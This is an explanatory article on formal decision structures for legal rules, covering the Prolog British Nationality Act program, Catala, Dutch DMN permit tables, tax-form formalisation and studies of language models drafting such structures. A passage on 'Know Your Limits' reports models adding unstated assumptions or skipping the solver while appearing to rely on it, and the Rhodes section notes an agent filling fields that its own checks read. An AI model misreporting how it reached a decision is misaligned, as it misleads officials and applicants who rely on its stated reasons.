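# Formal, checkable decision structures for legal reasoning by AI systems

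## What a checkable decision structure is, and what it can check

A decision structure is a formal, published statement of a legal rule. It sets out the rule's conditions, exceptions and consequence precisely enough for a program to run it or check a conclusion against it. Researchers have built such structures since the 1970s for fields including tax, nationality and pensions. Large language models have given them a new use. A model can read a statute and argue from it in fluent prose, but nobody can check that prose step by step like a calculation. In systems that combine the two, the model reads the law, and the structure fixes, checks or records what the model derives from it. Public authorities are the obvious users because they make large numbers of decisions about permits, benefits and taxes under written rules.

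### From an application to a decision

Suppose a girl is born in London in 1985, and neither of her parents is a British citizen or "settled" in the country. Being settled means, roughly, living there with no time limit on one's stay. In 1990 her mother becomes settled, and a year later the family applies to register the girl as a British citizen. The Home Office has to find the rule, establish the facts, apply the rule to them and give its reasons. An office that handles building permits or housing benefit has the same four tasks.

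The rule stands in a statute, a law that a legislature has enacted as a written text. Here it is section 1(3) of the British Nationality Act 1981, in its original wording. Rearranged for a program, it looks like this:

```
the child has a right to registration
  if  her place of birth is the United Kingdom
  and her date of birth is not earlier than the Act's start date
  and not [she is already a citizen under subsection (1) or (2)]
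  and a parent gains citizenship or settled status before she comes of age
  and someone applies for her registration before she comes of age
```

The top line is the legal consequence, the change the rule makes to someone's rights or duties. Each line below it is a condition (many papers say "predicate"), a separate requirement that a case meets or fails. An exception takes a case out of a rule that would otherwise cover it, and exceptions often appear far from the rule. If the father had been the one who settled, the answer would also depend on section 50, under which a man is the father of only his legitimate children, and then on section 47, under which the parents' later marriage can make a child legitimate.

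Fact mapping establishes the facts by using a birth certificate, immigration papers and a dated form to assign a value to each line. The derivation is the chain of steps from those values and the rule to the conclusion. The reasons come last, and the law in many countries requires an authority to give them.

Section 1(3) is unusually clear-cut. Other parts of the Act use open-textured terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The text does not settle how these terms apply to a given case, so an official has to judge whether they fit the person. Discretion, by contrast, is a power to choose among several lawful outcomes. Section 3(4), for example, lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, extend a twelve-month limit to six years if he "thinks fit", so granting and refusing the extension may both be lawful.

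### The Act as a program

The best-known early decision structure came from the same statute. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe how their group at Imperial College London translated much of the Act into Prolog, a programming language built on logic. Every rule has the form "A if B and C and …", with one conclusion and any number of conditions. To show A, the program tries to show B, then C. For each condition, it looks for another rule, a stored fact or a calculation, and asks the user if it finds none. A solver is a program like this one, which draws or checks conclusions from formal rules and facts by fixed, repeatable steps.

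In the worked example, the user asks whether a boy named Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks for his date of birth (3 May 1983), whether he was born in the United Kingdom and who his father is. Instead of answering that last question, the user can type "why", and the program prints the rules that make the father relevant. After some questions about the father, William, it concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", the program prints the derivation: Peter is alive on the date in question, he acquired citizenship at birth, the date falls after his birth, and nothing shows that he has lost his citizenship since. The user can then type "how" again for any of these steps. The printout is an early form of trace, the stored record of the steps, sources and values that led to a decision.

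In this small experiment, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two summer months of 1983, without expert legal help. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. The group did not intend the program for practical use and said it had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general.

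### Four questions behind "verifiable"

People who call a system like this verifiable may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Does the structure match the law?
2. Are the facts right?
3. Does the conclusion follow from the structure and the facts?
4. Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the decision?

A program can settle only one of them on its own, namely whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the values. A solver searches for a derivation, and anyone can run it again and get the same result. Prolog sometimes loops forever and misses a conclusion that the rules imply. But once a solver finds a derivation, a program can check it line by line.

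SARA, a benchmark of US tax cases, shows how much that leaves open. Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021), in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, report that a Prolog solver got every case right after experts had written the rules in Prolog and translated each case description into facts it could use. The perfect score therefore measures only the solver's inference, not the translation of the law and the facts into Prolog.

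Whether the structure matches the law is harder to check, as the nationality program shows. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats "not P" as true whenever every attempt to prove P fails. If the program applied this rule throughout, it would fail to prove that a foundling with unknown parents has a qualifying parent, conclude that the child has none, take the contrary as shown, and withhold citizenship. The Act is meant to do the opposite, but a solver would detect no error because every step would follow the program's logic. Sergot and colleagues saw the problem because they could read the section and knew its purpose. Their repair was to have the program prompt the user for the parents' status, and only once both parents were known. They compare a formalisation, the translation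 of legal text into a decision structure, to a set of axioms in mathematics. Theorems can be proved rigorously from axioms, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

The translation is still difficult when language models do it. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares nine model-written formalisations of ten provisions of European Union law by the decisions they lead to. The versions disagreed on concrete cases, and the structural similarity between two versions did not predict how far their decisions diverged. Some of the disagreements mirrored real controversies in the legal commentary, so checking against the text could not have produced a single right version. However, the models saw only the provision itself, without the neighbouring definitions or commentary that a lawyer would consult, which may explain some of the disagreement.

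Whether the facts are right depends on evidence. If William was not Peter's father, Peter may not be a citizen even though the derivation is valid. The program also treats an exception as inapplicable when it finds no proof that it applies, which is sensible only if somebody has looked for such proof. Some "facts" are actually legal judgements. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that the program leaves vague concepts to its user, while only courts and tribunals can decide with authority what those concepts mean. A user might answer "yes" to "good character" when a tribunal would not.

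In the Prolog program, the stated reasons always match the decision, because the explanation is a printout of the derivation that produced it. When a language model writes the explanation, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested models that were supposed to reason over formal versions of legal text or pass them to a solver. The models sometimes added assumptions they had not stated, or gave a plausible classification without calling the solver. A reader who saw only the answer and the formal version beside it would assume that the answer came from the formal version. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats verifying a decision and verifying its explanation as two tasks. A program can test whether the reasons in a letter are complete and consistent with the rules, but showing that the system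 acted on those reasons requires a trace from the run itself.

### Why the rule-based systems stalled

The nationality program was part of a wider movement. In the 1950s Layman Allen had proposed that lawyers use symbolic logic as a drafting tool, and in 1977 Thorne McCarty published TAXMAN, a program that reasoned about the taxation of corporate reorganisations. In the 1980s expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, dominated artificial intelligence, and law was a popular subject for them. In Britain, the Alvey Programme, which backed the Imperial College work, spent £200 million of public money across computing. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), which presents an expert system for Danish traffic law, dates the field's slowdown to the 2000s and finds few publications on legal expert systems after 2010. *Catala* (2021), on a programming language for statutes, says that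 the logic-programming approach "never took hold" in industry or in the large organisations that run such systems.

One common explanation is the work of encoding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" of expert systems in general. Specialists often could not put into words what they knew, and turning what they did say into rules took long collaboration with engineers. Sergot and colleagues found the first problem "almost entirely absent" for statutes, since the law is already in writing. Their difficulty came later, when they had to revise their rules. When they reached section 47, on children who become legitimate through a marriage, they had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z", along with every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, they write, it was "largely a matter of luck"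 whether a small amendment was easy or forced a major rebuild. Parliament amends statutes all the time, so an agency would have faced this problem for as long as it used such a system.

The other explanation is vagueness. The program handled an undefined term by assuming that it applied and adding it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The assumption is explicit, and the answer is quite useful when Peter's character is not in doubt, but it doesn't resolve a dispute that is entirely about his character.

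Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, thinks both explanations are too kind. He argues that the builders wrongly assumed law has an agreed core that could be written down. Lawyers win by arguing for one reading against another, and he finds it hard to imagine two of them presenting rival printouts to a judge. He also says the designers never found out what their users needed; a system to help magistrates with sentencing, for example, never got beyond demonstrations. Leith had opposed the movement since the early 1980s and calls his article a personal view, so his verdict that it had no successes at all calls for some caution. His best evidence, interviews with practising barristers, concerns contested court cases, which differ from the thousands of similar files that a pensions office works through.

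The record there is better than he allows. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, cites a British system of the 1980s for forecasting retirement pensions that greatly reduced the error rate. For comparison with human officials, he reports experiments suggesting that they typically got more than 20% of decisions wrong under the Dutch General Assistance Act, and a parliamentary committee's figure of 50% for the British Disability Living Allowance in 2004. Bench-Capon is defending the tradition he worked in, and the pension result rests on a single conference paper from 1988. Still, *Catala* assumes that large public and private bodies run legal expert systems on which millions of people depend. The research programme and the hope of a general method stalled, but rule-based systems stayed in use for routine work of this kind.

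### What language models changed

In earlier systems, someone had to read the statute and turn it into rules, then read each applicant's papers and turn them into values. Until recently, no program could do either task at scale from ordinary text. A language model can attempt both in seconds. It will also give an answer on whether a stated excuse is "reasonable", a question the Prolog program had to leave to its user. A language-model agent is a model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by opening documents, calling a solver and using the results.

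None of this comes with a guarantee. A model produces text that is likely given its training and its input, and no fixed set of rules stands behind a sentence for anyone to inspect. Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, list the familiar troubles in legal work: opaque reasoning, misread context and hallucination, the confident statement of things that are not so. Exceptions seem to be a particular weak spot. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models fail on chains of exceptions, where one provision qualifies another that qualifies a third, and remarks that logicians developed formal tools for this very problem decades ago. (The paper also presents a solver-based module of its own, so it has a stake in the finding.)

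Language models and formal solvers have opposite weaknesses, which makes combining them attractive but difficult. Formal reasoning needs every assumption spelled out, and legal text leaves many of them open. Each assumption written into the structure makes the result easier to check, but it also rules out a reading that a court might have preferred in a case nobody foresaw. If the model leaves the assumption implicit, that reading stays open, but nobody can replay the reasoning. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) aims for both checkable results and room for interpretation. Its agents argue for prosecution and defence, and a solver tests their claims against formalised statutes, though the solver can only work on the facts and provisions that the agents extract. In the comparison in *Know Your Limits*, accuracy was highest when the model reasoned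 over the formal text by itself. The solver was more conservative because it accepted only what strictly followed.

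## Writing a statute as a structure that can be run

In the Netherlands, people who want to install an alarm system or put up a wind turbine can check whether they need a permit by answering questions on a government website, the Omgevingsloket. The site determines the result using decision structures that specialists wrote from the Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*), the law on the country's physical environment. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) collected 95 of these structures, with the legal articles they were based on, to find out how well a language model could have drafted them.

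One of the smaller structures concerns wind-turbine noise. It determines whether the builder has an "information duty", a duty to notify the authorities before construction, or whether only the general rules apply. It has four yes/no inputs, which allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of answers. Five rows cover all of them (a dash means that the answer makes no difference):

| Generates electricity | Rotor over 2 m | In a farm of three or more | In the North Sea | Result | Combinations |
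|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | – | general rules only | 8 |
| yes | no | – | – | general rules only | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | – | general rules only | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | general rules only | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | no | information duty | 1 |

Only one combination triggers the duty. A farmer who puts up a single electricity-generating turbine with a three-metre rotor has to notify the authorities. If he puts up two, he still has to, because two turbines are fewer than a farm of three. If the rotor measures exactly two metres, he doesn't. A larger wind farm doesn't have to notify them either, which may look odd, and the table doesn't show whether this is the law or an error. A reviewer has to check the article to find out.

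### From the articles to the rows

The first step is to choose the relevant provisions, which are rarely all in one place. Researchers have, for example, several times formalised section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute. Subsection (a) lets people sell their home without paying tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Subsection (b) caps the tax-free gain at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraws the benefit from anyone who used it for another sale in the past two years. A program built from subsection (a) alone would run without errors but exempt far too much gain. In the Dutch data, Graus began with the articles that the structures cite and followed their cross-references, which raised the number of article references from 316 to 343.

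Next, the author splits the text into conditions. The words "and" and "or" can make this difficult. *How L4 Approaches Law*, from the documentation for L4, a formal language for laws and contracts, gives the phrase "A, B, C and D or E" and lists at least four ways to read it. On one reading E is enough by itself, and on another it can only replace D. The author has to choose one reading to write the rule in a formal language. Other conditions are missing from the text. Section 121 doesn't say whether the two years of ownership and the two years of residence have to overlap (they don't), and a regulation sets the length of a year at 365 days. The language described in *Catala* leaves out "year" as a unit of time, so whoever writes the rule has to define it. Some conditions need human judgement, and the author marks those instead of replacing them with formal definitions.

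Programmers usually list special cases first and end with a catch-all, while statutes state the general rule first and qualify it later, sometimes by an instruction to replace words. The $500,000 cap, for instance, takes effect "by substituting" that figure for $250,000 in an earlier paragraph. Lawsky (2017), in *A Logic for Statutes*, argues that standard logic models such reasoning poorly and that at least some of it is defeasible, meaning that a conclusion holds until an exception defeats it. Her account assumes that someone has already settled what the words mean. Reviewers in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses new legal scholarship, reject the premise that a statute as complex as the tax code can be reduced to rules at all. Their objection applies more strongly to encoding an entire code than to encoding four questions about a turbine.

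The author also defines the inputs and outputs, preferably before writing any logic. In Catala, a declaration lists every person, date, amount and yes/no condition that the rules will use. The program stops if it reaches a value that nobody supplied. The Dutch outcome structures end in one of four results: the activity falls outside the rules, general rules apply, the builder must notify, or the builder needs a permit.

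Every element of the encoded statute needs a link to its source and a date. Catala programs place each paragraph of the statute directly above its code, so when a paragraph is amended, the maintainer can see which lines need changing. According to a Jotwell review, the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky and her collaborators wrote such code by having a lawyer and a computer scientist sit at one computer and discuss each section until they agreed on the translation. The date matters because an authority may have to decide an old case under the old rule. US tax forms change every year, so the programs for the 2024 and 2025 tax years cannot simply replace each other.

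The last step is to write test cases. An author can test all 16 combinations for the turbine, but ten yes/no inputs give 1,024, and amounts and dates have too many possible values to list. The useful tests are therefore those just on either side of a threshold, such as rotors of 2.0 and 2.1 metres. Somebody must work out the expected answers from the law, because answers taken from the structure would repeat its mistakes. Independent checking also finds errors in systems already in use. While formalising French family benefits, the designers of Catala found a bug in the official program.

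### The same rule in four notations

In Prolog, the logic language of the British nationality program, the turbine rule takes five lines:

```
information_duty(T) :-
    generates_electricity(T),
    rotor_over_2m(T),
    \+ in_farm_of_three(T),
    \+ in_north_sea(T).
```

In Prolog, `\+` means "not", so leaving the North Sea question blank counts as answering "no" and can subject the person to the duty.

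*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) observes that general-purpose logic languages often miss distinctive features of legal reasoning, so researchers keep building their own. One of these, PROLEG, gives a conclusion a default value when evidence is absent, which suits disputes about the burden of proof. Catala builds the general rule and its exceptions into the language. Slightly simplified, the turbine rule might read:

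```
rule information_duty under condition
    generates_electricity and rotor_over_2m
    consequence fulfilled
exception rule information_duty under condition in_farm_of_three
    consequence not fulfilled
exception rule information_duty under condition in_north_sea
    consequence not fulfilled
```

A Catala definition has a condition, a consequence and a list of exceptions. The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, that exception supplies the result. If none applies, the program checks the condition and, if it holds, returns the consequence. If two or more apply, the program stops with an error, which is much better than silently picking one when they give different answers. A wind farm of three or more turbines in the North Sea meets both exceptions above, so under that definition four of the 16 combinations would produce an error even though both exceptions give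 the same answer. Joining the two exceptions with "or" removes the error.

The Dutch portal uses decision tables in the Decision Model and Notation (DMN) standard. Each table has a "hit policy", which determines what happens when a case matches more than one row. The five-row table above uses UNIQUE, which allows only one match. Under FIRST, the topmost matching row applies, so two rows are enough. The first row (yes, yes, no, no) leads to the duty, and the second (four dashes) leads to general rules only. The order of the rows then carries legal meaning, because no turbine would ever trigger the duty if they were swapped. Larger structures connect many small tables in a network. The 95 Dutch structures average 29 nodes and 66 rules, and about nine in ten rules test a single condition.

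The fourth notation is a constraint, a statement that must be true of every case:

duty ⇔ electricity ∧ (rotor > 2 m) ∧ ¬farm ∧ ¬North Sea

Here ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Z3, a widely used solver, looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, or proves that there are none. A user can give it facts and get a result, or fix the result and ask which facts would produce it. If a question is unanswered, the solver can show that both results are still possible. It can also search for a case where two versions of a rule give different results.

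For a short list of yes/no questions, the table is probably the best choice, since an official can read it without training. It is less suitable for a provision like section 121, where exceptions qualify other exceptions and one paragraph applies another as though the spouses had never married. Catala keeps the statute's own order in such cases, and its designers used a proof assistant to prove that the core steps of translating Catala into ordinary program code preserve its meaning. The constraint form is most useful for examining a rule, and an office could keep it alongside the version it runs.

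### How well a model drafts a structure

This work requires people who understand both law and modelling, and few people do. Graus tested whether a language model could take over the modelling. He gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the relevant articles and one finished structure as an example, and had it write a new network of decision tables. He used four versions of the prompt, which contained the legal text alone, the text with labels for who does what to whom, the text with the list of inputs and outputs, or the text with both additions. He ran each version five times for each of the 95 structures, which produced 1,900 drafts.

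The list of inputs and outputs helped most. Similarity scores, on a scale with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.32 to 0.43 (37%) for drafts of structures that determine the regulatory outcome. They rose from 0.36 to 0.55 (54%) for structures that check whether a notification or application meets the filing requirements. Once the model had the list, the labels added no measurable improvement. Without the list, the model invented about one and a half times as many inputs as the specialists had used.

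Graus took each list from the finished structure, so the model received part of the answer. He argues that an expert would have to work out the relevant questions and possible results anyway. That is fair, but an expert without the finished structure might choose a less suitable list, which might reduce the gains.

Drafts with a structure similar to the original did not always give the same results. Graus could run 58 of the structures on every combination of their inputs, 13,080 combinations in all. On average, the drafts gave the same result as the original in 51% of cases with the list and 53% with the list and the labels. The portal's second structure for wind-turbine noise checks whether the builder's notification is complete. One draft of it scored 0.85 for similarity but gave the right result in 30% of cases.

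The explanation is that the similarity score ignores the rules inside the tables. It compares the lengths of the shortest paths between nodes, and distinguishes nodes only as inputs, decisions or outputs. Suppose a draft of the four-question turbine structure replaced every "and" with "or", so that any one of the four answers was enough for the duty to apply. The network would be the same and score a perfect 1, but the draft would agree with the original in only two of the 16 combinations of answers.

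Conversely, a draft for alarm systems scored only 0.37 for similarity but matched every result. It had two decision nodes where the specialists had nine. Roughly half the nodes in the Dutch structures pass a value along unchanged, and the model left out nearly all of these. Graus calls this a valid simplification, though he adds that it depends on the purpose of the extra nodes. Their names record stages of processing, such as what the user entered and whether the program checked it, so an authority that wants a detailed trace might prefer to keep them.

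The share of matching results is an imperfect measure as well, because it counts every combination equally. A turbine structure that always returned "general rules only" would score 94% but miss the only case in which the duty arises. Results also varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. In the best of five runs, 19 of the 58 structures matched completely and 29 matched in at least 90% of cases. But identifying the best draft requires a finished structure for comparison, which an authority writing a new one doesn't have. Graus concludes that experts should define the inputs and outputs, let the model draft the structure, and then verify the result.

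He tested only one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. His figures are therefore a weak guide to what newer models can do.

### Repair against completed tax returns

*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with US tax forms. Its system first extracts every cell of a form and creates an empty function for each cell that needs a calculation. A language model fills in the functions from the official instructions, using Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The system then runs the program on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and compares the results cell by cell. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites its function, for up to 20 rounds. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines and covers 26 forms. The final test uses returns that certified public accountants wrote for a separate benchmark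 and that were not used in the repairs.

In the paper's headline result, the most advanced model, GPT-6, gets 66% of returns right when it fills them in directly, with web search but no program, and the full system gets 100% right on 51 unseen returns. When GPT-6 translated the forms into a program in a single pass, it got 95% right for the 2025 tax year and 100% for 2024, so the repair loop could add at most five points for 2025 and nothing for 2024.

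Results for other models are more mixed. The table shows the share of 2025 returns with every cell correct. In "general debugging", the model revises the whole program after seeing how it ran.

| Model | Direct answer with web search | Program in one pass | General debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
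| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Cell-by-cell repair helped GPT-5.5 recover from poor results, while the two Claude models did better with general debugging. For the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 reached only 35% with cell-by-cell repair, largely because it never got line 35a right. That line gives the refund, so one bad function made every return with a refund wrong. General debugging can also make a program worse, as it did when it lowered the score of GPT-6's 2024 program from 100% to 86%.

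In the 2025 figures, all the direct-answer percentages are multiples of 2 and all the program percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the two methods were tested on sets of 50 and 40 returns instead of the same 51. The difference between 66% and 100% may therefore partly reflect which returns were used, though a gap that wide is unlikely to come from the choice of returns alone.

The system could make repairs because the right answers were already known. OpenTaxSolver's returns include the intermediate values as well as the final tax, so the system could trace a wrong total to a particular cell. It needed very few examples. The 2024 repair set had at most two per form and still exercised 95% of the cells, but it covered only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take for different taxpayers. The accountants' returns covered 73%. A program can pass all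 of these returns and still be wrong for a taxpayer whose path none of them covered.

To look beyond the test returns, Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's program and had an AI coding tool try to prove that each was equivalent to a reference version. It succeeded for 43. For the other seven, it found inputs on which the two versions differed. Six of the differences were errors in the model's code. In a Virginia form, for example, the program looked for an input called "SpouseDOB" when the label was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon, so it never counted an elderly spouse as over 65. The seventh error was in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

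Most permit and benefit rules lack worked cases with every intermediate value filled in. An authority could have its officials write some, and the small size of the repair set suggests that this need not take long. But tax forms have another advantage. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, points out that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) forms are already formalisations of tax law, with computational steps for taxpayers to follow. The hardest part, deciding what the statute requires, had therefore been done before the model started.

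### When the statute gives two answers

Section 121 shows what that work can involve. Suppose a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry on 15 January 1999, and exactly a year later he sells the house because her place of work has changed. She has lived there for only 12 of the required 24 months, so the couple doesn't qualify for the $500,000 cap. Under subsection (b), their limit is instead the sum of what each spouse could claim if unmarried. Subsection (c) gives people who move for work a partial benefit by scaling down the limit in (b)(1) or (b)(2), "whichever is applicable", but it doesn't specify which limit that is for such a couple.

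If each spouse has a separate limit, he gets the full $250,000 and she gets half, $125,000, for a total of $375,000. If the couple has a joint limit, they get half of $500,000, or $250,000. The statute supports both answers on the same facts. Lawyers have conventions for resolving apparent contradictions, such as preferring the later statute or the more specific rule, but Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that they don't help here because Congress enacted the whole section at once and at one level of detail. The Treasury and the IRS have chosen separate limits, which usually favours the taxpayer, so hardly anyone is in a position to challenge the choice in court.

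A program cannot simply keep both answers. In standard logic, a contradiction lets you prove anything, so two conflicting rules could corrupt unrelated results. *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky, 2026) uses a theorem prover to establish the conflict in section 121. Lawsky argues that Congress, the courts and agencies should resolve such conflicts, and that code should represent the law as they have resolved it. Otherwise, a programmer might resolve a conflict alone, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. Catala reduces that risk by requiring the code's author to rank conflicting rules explicitly.

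Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, tried using language models in this search. They first asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to find the conflict by itself. It failed both with a general prompt and when told that two rules sometimes gave different outcomes. It succeeded only when the prompt quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable". Giving it a Prolog version of the section did not improve the score. Each prompt ran only once in the main experiment, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-4o and even weaker evidence about its successors.

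They then turned the Prolog version, which GPT-4o had drafted, into a detector. Comparing the draft with Lawsky's published code, with help from GPT-5, exposed four errors. The draft contained only one of the two readings, so it could not have found a conflict between them. It scaled the benefit by the period of residence alone, whereas the statute uses the shortest of three periods. It reduced the benefit even for people who met the two-year test, and it let one spouse's history satisfy the conditions for both.

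The corrected program calculates both readings and looks for facts on which they differ. When Yadamsuren and colleagues varied the time since one spouse last used the exemption, the readings differed at 1 to 23 months and agreed from 24 months on. A comparison with Lawsky's Z3 results showed the same pattern and revealed another gap in the statute. The joint reading needs a way to combine the two spouses' periods, but section 121 doesn't provide one. The readings conflict if the program uses the shorter or the longer period, but agree if it uses the average. Whether a program reports an inconsistency can therefore depend on an assumption its author added.

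The study confirmed a conflict that Lawsky had already found and the Treasury had settled. It doesn't show that a model can discover unknown conflicts, and the four errors suggest that a model's first draft may hide a conflict by encoding only one side of it. Marks sees the most promise in checking bills before they become law, and expects this to be easiest for a new, self-contained scheme. Most tax bills amend scattered provisions, and drafters would need the existing sections in code before they could test such a bill.

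## Marking the conditions that need judgement

When a publicly funded secondary school in the Madrid region has more applicants than places, admission rules determine who has priority. Most are as definite as the Dutch turbine rules. For example, having a sibling at the school or living in the same education district counts in a pupil's favour. But the authorities may also send pupils to a school in another district in a case of force majeure, which the rules don't define. Each school may also add a criterion of its own. An author cannot turn either provision into a yes/no row without adding something the law doesn't contain. The author can instead mark such conditions and decide what should happen when a case reaches one.

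### Three kinds of condition in one procedure

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)*, use the Madrid procedure to show how a program can represent both provisions. A simple test separates them from the ordinary conditions. Suppose two careful officials agree on all the facts of a case but give different answers:

| Kind of condition | Example | What the disagreement means |
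|---|---|---|
| Settled by data | The family lives in the school's district | One official has made a mistake |
| Open-textured term | A closed school is a case of force majeure | A court can say which official is right |
| Discretion | The school gives priority to foreign pupils | Both decisions may be lawful |

The Court of Justice of the European Union defines force majeure as abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances, outside a party's control, whose consequences the party could not have avoided even with all due care. This definition narrows the concept, but it doesn't settle whether a burst pipe that closes a school for a term counts.

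Whether a condition is an open-textured term or a matter of discretion affects what an applicant can challenge. As Arias and his co-authors describe Spanish law, a court may check whether the right body acted, whether it followed the procedure and served the rule's purpose, whether the facts were right, and whether it applied a term like force majeure correctly. The court may not ask why a school preferred one lawful criterion to another. Marking force majeure as discretion therefore hides a question that a court would have answered, while treating the school's criterion as a matter of interpretation makes the program search for a single right answer that doesn't exist.

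Legal philosophers dispute where this line runs. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises H. L. A. Hart's view that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt" around it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) contrasts his view that judges exercise discretion in the penumbra with Ronald Dworkin's view that they are still interpreting the law. A builder can mostly set that dispute aside and ask who makes the final decision. For force majeure it is a court, and for the extra criterion it is the school.

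Legislators choose some open terms on purpose, so more careful drafting would not remove them all. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes words such as "reasonable" and "fair" as a way to let courts decide case by case where a strict rule would produce an unjust result.

Splitting a rule into smaller conditions often reduces how much needs judgement. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can check the deadline, and a person only has to judge whether a conflict is "material". Even a judgement can have checkable parts. *Closing the Loop* gives the example of a constitutional balancing test, where a program could check that the decision discusses every right affected, but not that it weighs them well. A decision that involves no discretion can still require judgement. In Spain, a council must grant a planning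 licence if the application meets the requirements, but working out whether it does can take a lot of legal interpretation.

### Why a model shouldn't draw the line alone

A language model could go through a whole statute in minutes and mark which conditions need judgement and which a fixed procedure can settle from stated facts. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested how far different models would agree on this sorting. He gave 832 conditions to four models from three companies: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Some conditions were clear by design, such as instructions about writing that a program can check. Another 231 came from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, and 73 came from the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit.

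Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the conditions from regulations.

The lowest κ is between GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions as checkable, and Llama labelled 145. Both labelled 39 as checkable and 84 as needing judgement, so they agreed on 123 of 231, or 0.532. Two raters labelling at random in the same proportions would agree on about 0.418, so κ is (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20. At least one of the four models disagreed with the others on 61% of the regulatory conditions.

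Neither model was stricter on both sets of rules, so the choice between them can't rest on strictness alone. On the regulations, Llama accepted nearly every condition that GPT-4o did, and others too. On the credit agent's rules, GPT-4o accepted 62 of the 73 conditions and Llama accepted 48. By Rhodes's reference labels, GPT-4o wrongly called 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulations checkable, but 71% of those in the agent's rules (17 of 24). Rhodes thinks the wording of the rules led to the models' errors. A rule that mentions a field called "customer_consent_logged" looks like a simple lookup, but the agent itself fills in that field, so the lookup would only show what the agent had entered.

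The two possible errors have very different consequences. If a model wrongly marks "material" as needing no judgement, the program may clear every disclosure that mentions any conflict, and nobody will notice. If the model wrongly marks the three-day deadline as needing judgement, somebody pays for a model or a person to compare two dates, which is wasteful but shows up in the bill.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more without making them reliable. With a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of contested conditions fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for the FINRA guidance. However, on the 71 conditions where the models newly agreed, only 58% of the answers matched the reference labels, whereas answering "checkable" every time would have matched 75%. When Rhodes used eight different examples, also correct, the models newly agreed on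 a partly different set of conditions and matched the labels on 76% of them.

A language model assigned those reference labels, so the accuracy figures are provisional, though the κ values don't depend on the labels. Rhodes also had a person sort 53 FINRA rules. The models agreed with one another about as poorly as before (κ of 0.34 to 0.48), but this time all of them leaned towards caution. The models are now old. The only later one he tried, a small reasoning model, was the most permissive of all, but that result is weak evidence about a current frontier model.

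His own remedy is a procedure called COVER, which first nominates the conditions that all the models call checkable. On the regulations, 97% of the nominations were right, but they included only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, 83% were right. COVER then has a model write the check and tests it. The check must do more than hand the whole question back to a model, and it may read only fields that the agent can't write. Its result must change when the relevant values change and stay the same when someone rewords the record. Twenty of the agent's 73 conditions passed, and 17 of those were right. That accuracy is hardly good enough for decisions about people's benefits. A check can also pass every test while covering only one of the three duties in its rule.

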